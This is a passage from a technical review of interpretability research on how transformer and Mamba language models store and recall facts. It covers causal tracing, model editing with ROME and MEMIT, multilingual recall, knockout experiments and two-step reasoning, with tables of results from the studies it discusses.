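If tracing showed where to edit, the facts with the largest tracing effects at layer 6 should be the easiest to rewrite there. Instead, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variance in the rewrite score each factor explains:

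| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing improves the prediction by only 0.1 percentage points.

These numbers look more dramatic than they are because ROME almost always worked, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except layer 28, the last. Layer 28 had to do worse wherever the facts were stored, because ROME changes the output at the last subject token, and after the final MLP no attention sublayer remains to carry the change to the last position. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from this layer.

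But the main finding held beyond this experiment. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship in GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE questions, or when they scored rewordings and similar subjects. Locating facts by setting states to zero instead of tracing them gave the same result.

### Four other editing tasks

Replacing a fact may simply be the wrong task for this comparison, since causal tracing measures what brings the true answer back. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants that resemble tracing more closely. The original task is called Error Injection. In their example, the model knows that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

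| Task | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Intact | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more probable |

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more unexplained than in the first experiment. Even so, adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

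The clearest relationship appeared in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. Hase and colleagues concluded by elimination that the noise in the subject explains the difference. They ruled out the choice of target answer because results were similar for "Sweden", "Spain" and the answer from the noisy run. They also ruled out whether the edit raises or lowers a probability, because Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification gave similar results. When the subject is noisy, the edit has to supply information that the state has lost, much as restoring a clean state does in causal tracing, whereas with an intact subject it only has to compete with information already there.

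Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The traces can still be right. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where states carry a fact, which differs from where an edit works best.

### Why an edit can work away from the fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. The architecture makes this plausible. An edit at layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged, so if those layers have already added "Spain" to the subject's state, the new value only has to outweigh it. An edit at layer 1 would have to be strong enough to outweigh what later layers add.

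This explanation predicts that edits can succeed at almost any layer, as they did in GPT-J, provided later attention can still read the result. It also predicts that the old fact survives and may return when a prompt weakens the edit's effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which carefully crafted prompts made edited models revert to their original knowledge.

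Another explanation is the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing may correctly identify the layers that hold a fact, but a new fact could be stored just as well in neighbouring layers, which would explain the lack of correlation. The conjecture also undermines their own confirmation, because a successful edit at layer 18 can't show that the old fact was stored there if the edit would have worked equally well at layer 14. Nor does it fully explain the results of Hase and colleagues, because it covers only the middle layers, while ROME scored highly in GPT-J from layer 1 to layer 25 of 28.

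Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works when it changes any step the model needs to process the subject, whether or not that step retrieves the fact. If so, edits should work better at layers on a fact's minimal path than at layers the path skips, and the best layers should differ between facts. They didn't edit any facts to test this. ROME's success at widely separated layers of GPT-J is a problem for a strict version of the proposal, although Hochman and colleagues found their paths in other models. Editing the same facts at necessary and skipped layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B would test the proposal directly.

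Overriding fits the evidence best because it explains both why edits succeed so widely and why old facts can resurface. It doesn't rule out the other two explanations, since some layers may be easier to override than others.

### Editing random components

A more general objection is that a powerful enough edit may work almost anywhere. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used classifiers to select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished truthful from untruthful answers. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, but doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

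They then replaced the fixed vectors with the best edits they could find by training. The selected heads now did about as well as fine-tuning attention output weights throughout the model, but random heads were often just as good. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five matched that fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the classifier test. The selected heads had done better earlier largely because the fixed vectors were a poor edit.

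The study concerns attention heads and a general behaviour, so it doesn't show that random MLPs store facts as well as middle-layer ones. But ROME also trains its value vector to produce the desired answer, which gives it similar freedom. Meng and colleagues' comparison across layers and tokens is a partial safeguard. It would be stronger evidence if they had also searched for the best possible edit at each location, since a location can score badly just because ROME's way of choosing keys and values suits it less.

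### How well edits survive realistic testing

All this evidence depends on the edits working. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, then tested them like ordinary question-answering systems. Six editing methods scored an average of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% under the usual tests in editing research.

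Two features of the usual tests inflate the scores most. Teacher forcing feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer, so a model that gets "Wilhelm" wrong can still get credit for "Conrad". The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever comes next. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In Llama-3-8b, letting the model stop by itself lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%. With instructions in the prompt, the same change lowered it from 78.3% to 55.6%.

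The average of 38.5% includes two methods that did much worse than ROME and MEMIT. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 successive edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (corrected version) | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |

So a single ROME edit still corrects most errors. The collapse after 1,000 edits is a different problem, because the models also got wrong almost all the unrelated questions they had previously answered correctly. MEMIT does better when it inserts all the facts in one batch, though no method that Yang and colleagues tested with batches exceeded 30% after 1,000 edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had reported a similar decline in GPT-J, which lost almost three times as many earlier edits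 with ROME as with MEMIT.

Liu and colleagues tested whether an edit changes what the model treats as true or just attaches a new word to a name. They edited models to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the researchers instead edited in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English, the models still answered "English" to the prompt without "not". All nine editing methods failed the negation test on all four datasets, and all did much worse when the models had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false.

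The causal mask helps explain the first failure. "Not" comes after the name, so the state at "Darrieux" is the same in both prompts and promotes "English" in both. Only computation at later positions could reverse this effect. An unedited model has the same limitation, so the failure is evidence against editing only to the extent that models handle negation better for facts they learned in training.

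Edits can also disturb facts they weren't meant to change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer model on 2,048 invented entities arranged in circles, with relations such as "two steps clockwise". The model's internal representations formed a matching ring. Using ROME to change one entity's neighbour distorted the ring and sometimes destroyed it, and the model then got other facts wrong. The damage grew with the distance between the old neighbour and the new one. Editing facts about the days of the week, which also form a cycle, caused similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models. Many facts about people have no such regular structure, so changing an athlete's sport may do less harm than changing the order of the days.

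## Do different models recall facts in the same layers?

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by tracing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the right layers may differ in models with other designs or training data. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues compared 17 models with 12 to 48 layers: five GPT models, three LLaMA models, five Qwen2.5 models and four models with DeepSeek in their names. They tested each model on 100 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly, and focused on the last subject token.

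### Three tests on 17 models

The first test restores clean attention or MLP outputs after adding noise to the subject, as in the original causal traces. In the GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP outputs had the largest effects. In the Qwen models, early attention outputs had large effects too. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large (36 layers), unlike in the other GPT models.

Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to check whether a few layers account for most of the effect:

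G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2 · L · Σᵢ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the effect of layer i and L is the number of layers. If four layers each have an effect of 1, G is 0. If one has an effect of 4 and the others have none, G is 24 / 32 = 0.75, the maximum for four layers. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of layers increases. In Qwen2.5 1.5B (28 layers), the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer, while in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and LLaMA 3.2 1B (16 layers) it was spread more evenly.

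The second test, severing, restores a clean state but holds the attention or MLP outputs at their noisy values, much as Meng and colleagues did when they froze the MLPs. This table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layers with the most concentrated effects:

| Model | Layers | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.3% | 69.5% |
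| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 16 | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.1% | 83.6% |

The third test sets the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counts how many of the model's top 50 tokens relate to the subject. This count resembles the attributes rate, but it also includes tokens close enough in meaning to a word from the Wikipedia paragraphs. Zeroing early MLPs caused the main drop in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 3.2 1B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, zeroing early attention also caused a substantial drop.

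### Why severing and zeroing disagree

Attention seems to matter less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL when measured by severing, but more when measured by zeroing. Choe and colleagues trust zeroing. They argue that information can take other routes when one attention layer is severed, but not when an MLP is severed, because an MLP works on each token separately.

The two results may also differ because of what the restored state already contains. Suppose attention in the fourth layer of Qwen brings "Angela" to the position of "Merkel". A clean state taken from "Merkel" after that layer already contains the whole name, so severing later attention does little harm. Zeroing starts from an intact run and removes the fourth layer's contribution, so "Angela" never reaches "Merkel". Both results would then be right, and attention would be necessary for a short step early on.

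The tests also measure different things. Severing tests measure the probability of the correct answer, while zeroing tests measure words related to the subject, which can disappear without changing the answer. The sizes of the drops aren't comparable between models either, because a window of five layers covers 31% of the layers in LLaMA 3.2 1B but only 10% of those in GPT-2 XL.

These results suggest that early attention matters in addition to MLPs, as *Too Late to Recall* also found, but not that Qwen relies on attention instead of MLPs. Severing the MLPs removed more of the effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B than in GPT-2 XL, and restoring them helped throughout the Qwen family. Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLPs. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicts where an edit works, so someone would have to test this recommendation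 by editing.

### Does the architecture cause the difference?

Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but their comparison of design choices doesn't identify a cause. Qwen2.5 1.5B has wider MLPs than GPT-2 XL, but LLaMA 3.1 8B, which follows the GPT pattern, has even wider ones. The total number of attention heads doesn't separate the groups either, since GPT-2 XL has 1,200, which falls between the 336 and 1,920 of the Qwen models they compared. LLaMA and Qwen also use the same variant of attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and have vocabularies of similar size.

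The researchers also suspected that Qwen needs attention to join the tokens of multi-token names. They repeated the restoring test with 100 single-token subjects, and the difference between the model families remained. They take this as evidence that the reliance on attention is intrinsic to Qwen. However, attention can still carry a single-token name. If the subject is the first token of the prompt, it can attend only to itself, so its clean attention output is a transformed copy of its own clean state. Restoring that output puts the name back into the noisy run, whether or not the attention weights store any facts.

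Two further results show that model family is a poor proxy for architecture. Zeroing early attention caused a clear drop in LLaMA 3.2 3B (28 layers) but not in the 1B and 8B models, although the restoring test showed no clear attention effect in the 3B model. The four DeepSeek models don't add a fourth architecture, because they are Qwen and LLaMA models trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They mostly behaved like the models they came from, although the 7B version gave inconsistent results. This suggests that later training leaves the pattern largely intact, but the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the original training data, because each base model comes with both.

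In a controlled test, researchers would train models from scratch on the same text with the same tokenizer, changing one design choice at a time and repeating each run with several random seeds. A more direct version would be to train the Qwen design on a LLaMA model's data and the LLaMA design on a Qwen model's data. Researchers would also have to trace the same facts in every model and use windows that cover the same fraction of each model's layers. The models could be small, since the contrast already appears at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

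### What stays the same across languages

Training data also differ in language, so a model might recall a fact differently when asked in Spanish than in English. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied English and ten other languages in three models in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers) and EuroLLM (9 billion, 42 layers) are decoder-only like GPT-2. mT5-XL (3.7 billion) has a 24-layer encoder that processes the whole prompt in both directions, and a 24-layer decoder that generates the answer and accesses the encoder's states through cross-attention. The researchers used only facts that a model recalled correctly, and dropped languages with too few of them. EuroLLM, for example, got 2,332 facts right in English but 31 in Persian, a language it was not trained on.

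The traces looked much the same in every language within each model, but differed more between models. EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token, as GPT-2 XL does, and in mT5 this site extended over all encoder layers. XGLM had no early MLP site, even for English. All three models depended on both MLPs and attention in the layers just before the output, whereas attention dominates there in GPT-2 XL.

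In the knockout experiments, information about the subject reached the last position mainly in later layers in every model. But in EuroLLM, blocking the non-subject tokens did the most harm in two separate ranges of layers, one early and one late, so the relation-then-subject order that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL doesn't fully describe that model.

The late range may partly reflect the choice of output language. To find out when the last position receives this information, Fierro and colleagues took its state from an English prompt and inserted it at the same layer of a prompt in another language. Here the English prompt is "France's capital is":

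| Prompt that receives the state | Answer | What the state already determines |
|---|---|---|
| El idioma oficial de Francia es (the official language of France is) | París | The relation |
| La capital de Alemania es (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin | The relation and the output language |

In the first row, the model gives a capital but spells it in Spanish. In the second, it gives the German capital and spells it in English, so the inserted state makes the model answer in English but doesn't yet contain "Paris". In XGLM and EuroLLM, the first kind of answer appeared at lower layers than the second, so the relation arrives before the language; the answer arrives last. In mT5, the relation and language arrived at about the same time, from around layer 15 of the decoder.

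An instruction formed in English thus works on a subject from a Spanish prompt. Fierro and colleagues conclude that subject enrichment is largely independent of language, while extraction is language-specific. The experiment shows that the subject states in the two languages are similar enough for the same instruction to work, but not that they contain the same facts. Because the study used only correct answers, it also doesn't explain why a model often knows a fact in one language but not in another.

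### Where recall fails in other languages

Lu, Zhang and colleagues examined these failures in *Paths Not Taken*. They asked Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) for 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. It answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly.

The researchers applied the logit lens at the last position. For correctly answered Japanese prompts, the English answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 10 and reached the top at layer 21 on average. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. They concluded that the model retrieves the fact in English and then converts it to Japanese, mostly in the MLPs of layers 22 to 27.

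On this account, recall can fail at retrieval or at conversion. Lu and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a conversion failure if the correct English word was the top token at layer 21, and as a retrieval failure otherwise. This gave 21.7% conversion failures and 78.3% retrieval failures, but the split depends heavily on the layer. By the paper's counts, the conversion share would be 12% at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. The matching rule is also lenient, since a fragment of the correct word counts as a match. About a quarter of the correct answers had no correct English word at layer 21, so the route through English may not be the only one.

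Lu and colleagues tried to repair each failure by adding a fixed vector to the state at the last position:

1. The translation vector is the average state in prompts that ask for a translation, minus the average state in factual prompts. The model can usually convert the words when asked, since it translated 56.1% of the answers correctly. With this vector added at layer 21, the share of correct English answers that it converted correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%, averaged over the five languages.
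2. The recall vector is the average state in prompts that begin with five solved examples. The researchers added it at layer 3, at double strength.

These are the shares of correct answers on the test set:

| Language | Unchanged | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
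| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

The gains are large for the three Asian languages and small for French. But the recall vector also raised accuracy in English by 11 points, even though English had no foreign-language failure to fix. Some of the vector's effect may come from indicating what kind of continuation is wanted, which a prompt without examples, such as "The official currency of Brazil is called the", leaves partly unclear. That would also explain why five solved examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), which compares factual recall in 17 languages, puts three examples before every question, which should reduce this problem.

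Removing attention heads gives better evidence for a shared mechanism. Lu and colleagues found the five heads that matter most for each relation in English and switched them off. Accuracy fell significantly on the non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly, but there was little or no effect on those it had answered wrongly. So the correct answers depend on the English heads, which the model barely uses when it fails. *PolyFact* (2026) similarly summarises the current view as being that gaps between languages need not mean that knowledge is missing, because a model can also fail to map the prompt into a shared representation or to express the result in the right language.

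The two studies differ on the final step. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last position encodes the output language before it encodes the answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, the answer appears first in English. Both could be true of one model if it encodes the target language while the answer is still in English, but nobody has run both tests on the same model. Training may also explain the difference, because XGLM and EuroLLM were built for 30 and 35 languages, while Llama models were trained on less multilingual text.

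### Recall without attention

Mamba, a family of language models introduced in 2023, has no attention heads and no separate MLPs. Each layer instead carries a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. In simplified form, the memory x and the output y at token t are

x(t) = A(t) · x(t−1) + B(t) · u(t)

y(t) = C(t) · x(t)

The input u comes from the current token, A determines how much of the old memory is kept, B determines what the layer writes to memory, and C determines what it reads from memory. A gate then scales the output, and a final matrix adds the result to the residual stream.

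Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers. They replaced the subject with another one, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, and restored individual states. As in GPT-2 XL, restoring states had strong effects in earlier layers at the last subject token and in later layers at the last position. The effect at the last subject token was strong up to about layer 46 and negligible after that, while the effect at the last position jumped to its maximum at the same point. This shift was sharper than in Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of about the same size.

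Inside the layers, the resemblance is weaker. The output of the memory path mattered only at the late site, like attention in GPT models. MLPs in transformers matter only at the early site, but no component of this model did. The final matrix mattered most at both sites, so one can't assign the subject's processing to a separate type of component. Edits with ROME confirmed that this matrix can hold a new fact. They worked across a range of early and middle layers and became less effective after about layer 43, where the subject's information starts to leave.

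### Knockout in a recurrent model

Cutting the connection between two tokens is harder when there are no attention weights. One can still write a Mamba output as a sum over earlier tokens. Suppose A is 0.5 at every step, B and C are 1, and the inputs of three tokens are 4, 2 and 1. The third output is then

y(3) = 0.25 · 4 + 0.5 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 3

The factors 0.25, 0.5 and 1 act like attention weights. Setting the first to zero removes the first token's contribution and leaves an output of 2. The other factors stay the same because, unlike in a transformer, no softmax makes them sum to one.

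But in Mamba-2.8b each input u is a blend of four neighbouring tokens, so removing one token's term leaves traces of it in the next three. When Sharma and colleagues tried this, the model could often still refer to the removed token. So they instead replaced a token's input to the memory path with an average value in ten layers at a time, which hides the token from all later ones. Across 700 facts, hiding the subject did harm in the earliest layers, where the model combines the tokens of the name, and again in layers 43 to 48 of 64. Hiding only the last subject token was most harmful around layers 20 and 21. Hiding the words outside the subject in the early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%.

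Endy, Grosbard and colleagues used the more precise cut anyway in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They set individual factors to zero, nine layers at a time, in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, using 672 facts that all the models answered correctly. Blocking information from the subject to the last position did the most harm in the late-intermediate layers of every model, about 70% of the way through Mamba. That agrees with layers 43 to 48 of 64. The similarity across models also strengthens the transformer results, because in Mamba the harm can't come from extra weight on the remaining tokens.

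The two Mamba studies seem to disagree about where the relation matters. Sharma and colleagues found that it matters in early-middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found that it matters in later ones. In GPT-2, the relation's tokens matter early. The Mamba results may differ because the two studies block different connections. Sharma and colleagues hide "owned" from every later word, which also prevents "by" and other words from combining with it, a step that could happen in early layers. Endy and colleagues block only the direct connection to the last position.

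When they blocked the last position's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They have no explanation for this. Blocking a connection can evidently change the output in ways that have little to do with the movement of facts, which is a reason to interpret the method's results cautiously.

Both approaches may also miss information that stays in the recurrent memory. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that, in Mamba-2, a lens applied to this memory reads intermediate concepts better than one applied to the residual stream.

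Sharma and colleagues suggest that transformers and Mamba resemble each other because both process text from left to right and so can't identify the whole subject before its name ends. Results from mT5 offer some support for this. Its encoder doesn't have that restriction, and the first token of the subject mattered almost as much there as the last.

### The layers side by side

Rows with the same letter can be compared because they come from one study that applied the same method to each model. Only study C also tested every model on the same facts. The rows marked D come from the locking experiment of Hochman and colleagues. Rows with different letters can't be compared, even for the same model, because the methods measure different things. Rows marked with a dash can't be compared with any other row.

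| Group | Model | Layers | Method | Where the subject is processed | Where the answer is extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Restoring (Choe and colleagues) | Early MLPs | Not measured |
| A | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 16 | Restoring | Early MLPs | Not measured |
| A | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | Restoring | Early MLPs and attention, mainly the fourth attention layer | Not measured |
| B | XGLM | 32 | Restoring, extraction events (Fierro and colleagues) | No early MLP site | Late MLPs and attention |
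| B | EuroLLM | 42 | Restoring, extraction events | Early MLPs | Late MLPs and attention |
| B | mT5-XL | 24 + 24 | Restoring, extraction events | All encoder layers | Cross-attention, with peaks at decoder layers 19 and 22 |
| C | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Knockout (Endy and colleagues) | Not measured | Subject arrives in late-intermediate layers |
| C | Mamba-1 2.8B | 64 | Knockout | Not measured | Subject arrives at about 70% of depth |
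| C | Mamba-2 2.7B | 64 | Knockout | Not measured | Subject arrives at about 70% of depth |
| D | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 32 | Locking | Up to about layer 5 | Not measured |
| D | Qwen3 8B | 36 | Locking | Up to about layer 8 | Not measured |
| – | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Restoring (Meng and colleagues) | MLPs around layer 17 | Attention around layer 32 |
| – | Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | Knockout, logit lens (Lu and colleagues) | Not measured | English answer by layer 21, other languages in layers 22–27 |
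| – | Mamba-1 2.8B | 64 | Restoring, hiding tokens (Sharma and colleagues) | Strong effects up to about layer 46 | Subject leaves in layers 43–48 |

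## What happens when a question needs two facts, or the prompt contradicts a stored one?

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two lookups, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity because it connects the two facts.

The order of the layers matters because each layer acts only once at each position. Suppose a ten-layer model stores its facts about places only in layers 2 to 5. If "Texas" is available after layer 3, layers 4 and 5 can still retrieve "Austin". If it becomes available only after layer 6, the computation has already passed the layers that link Texas to Austin. The model would then fail the Dallas question even though it can complete "The capital of Texas is".

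A model could avoid this problem by storing the same fact in several layers. It could also learn a direct link between Dallas and Austin, since the two names often occur together. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove the model took two steps, so researchers look for the bridge entity inside the model.

### Does the bridge entity appear inside the model?

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models (2023) with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

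To test the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", by a different singer. If the model identifies the singer, "Stevie" should be more probable with the original song. At the best layer, this was true of 71% of prompts in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared with 50% by chance.

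To test the second step, they calculated what happens when one nudges the same hidden state in the direction that makes "Stevie" more probable. If the model uses the bridge entity, its prediction should become more similar to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity as

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's output probabilities for the one-step and two-step prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution gives little probability to the tokens the other favours. At the best layer, the nudge raised consistency for 64% of prompts in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model. So larger models were better at the first step but not the second.

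Both tests succeeded together for at most 46% of prompts in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. The rate varied widely by type of question. In the 70B model, it was above 64% for 12 of the 52 types.

These percentages count any rise in a value, however small, whether or not the model answers correctly. They are evidence that a two-step route often exists, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be what mainly determines the answer. The layers are also hard to interpret, because the logit lens often reveals information only in layers after the one where the model retrieved it. In the 7B model, the first-step effect peaked at layer 31 of 32, which would leave almost no layers for the second step if the first step actually happened there.

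### Copying later states into earlier layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge entity with Patchscopes, which can read earlier layers. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a prompt like this one if the model still gave the answer without the song or the word "performer". They then compared prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it got wrong even though it could answer both single questions, such as "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is".

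Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity (such as "John Lennon" from the state at "Imagine") in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the group. For correctly answered prompts, it recovered the answer (such as "Yoko Ono") from the last position in 71% to 86% of cases, usually from higher layers than the bridge entity. In LLaMA 3 8B (2024, 32 layers), the average layer was 8.9 for the bridge entity and 13.5 for the answer.

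Patchscopes may place the first step too early, because the model can finish identifying the performer after it receives the inserted state.

If the first step sometimes finishes too late, giving the model another pass through its lower layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded a state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers in between then processed it a second time. They counted a failure as repaired if at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer:

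| Model | Layers | Average layer where the bridge entity is first readable (correct / failed prompts) | Failures repaired at the end of the first step ("Imagine") | Failures repaired at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
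| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures. This measure is generous because a failure counts as repaired if any one pair of layers works, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs in which the second layer is lower than the first. Some repairs may be due to chance, and inserting states from unrelated prompts would show how many. Biran and colleagues note that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

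The location of the successful patches supports the explanation better than the totals do. At the last position in LLaMA 2 13B, patches worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as we would expect if the second lookup had started too late.

The evidence on timing is mixed, since the bridge entity became readable later in failed prompts in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two. LLaMA 3 8B fits the explanation best. In its failed prompts, information from "Imagine" first reached the last position at layer 7.5 on average, compared with 10.2 in correct ones. The bridge entity became readable well after that, at layer 11.9, so the last position may have received the information before the first step was complete.

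### When the bridge entity becomes the answer

In Biran and colleagues' prompts, both relations come before the song, so the state at "Imagine" can already depend on "spouse" and "performer". In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied the harder order, with the entity first, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The bridge entity is Maria, and the correct answer is Leopold.

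They traced the prediction in Llama 2 7B (32 layers, numbered from 0) with a method called logit flow. It scores each neuron in the higher layers by how much its output v raises the log-probability of the predicted word s when added to the state h:

importance = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

Lower neurons often affect the answer only indirectly, so the method scores them by how strongly they activate important attention neurons above them.

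For one-step prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", Yu and colleagues found that the model looks up information at two places. In layers 7 to 20, it collects information about Mozart at his name, much as in subject enrichment. In layers 20 to 31, MLPs and attention at "mother" and at the last position combine this information with the relation to produce "Maria". The model can't favour "Maria" over "Leopold" at the name, because "mother" comes later in the prompt.

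Two-step prompts are difficult because of the second lookup. The state at "mother" can't depend on "spouse" either, so its upper layers favour "Maria", as in the one-step prompt. If attention copies this information to the last position at layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 remain to look up Leopold from Maria. These layers do raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" more.

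The researchers compared three candidate answers in 568 prompts about people. The correct answer ranked highest in 52.3% of prompts, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the first person's own relative (Mozart's spouse, in this example) in 5.3%. The position of the first relation had more influence when the bridge entity ranked highest than when the correct answer did. The researchers found a similar trend in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

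Biran and colleagues suggest that the late layers may lack the second fact, whereas Yu and colleagues find that these layers contain some of the knowledge needed, but that its effect is too weak to outweigh the bridge entity. The two problems could easily occur together, and both would be smaller if "Maria" reached the last position earlier.

### Building a route from higher to lower layers

Back attention is an added component that creates such a route. The model first processes the prompt as usual. At a chosen lower layer, back attention then computes

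B = softmax(Q(low) · K(high)ᵀ / √d) · V(high) · W

The queries Q come from the lower layer, while the keys K and values V come from higher layers, where "Maria" is already available. In ordinary attention, all three come from the same layer. W is an output matrix and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The model adds B to the input of the lower layer and runs the layers above it again.

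Yu and colleagues added a component called "back attention" to layer 6 of four existing models and trained only the new parameters. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. In the Mozart example, the component carried information from "mother" at layers 27–30 to the last position at layer 6, as intended.

The accuracy figures compare the original models with versions given extra training, so some of the gain may come from learning the format of the task. The models still failed more than half of the two-step questions. A small experiment on addition gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers trained every model from scratch on the same data. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8%, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. Back attention runs the single layer twice, which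 probably explains why its result is so close to the two-layer model's.

### An attribution graph for the Dallas question

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in October 2024, which correctly answers "Austin". Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, presents the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps that contribute to one answer.

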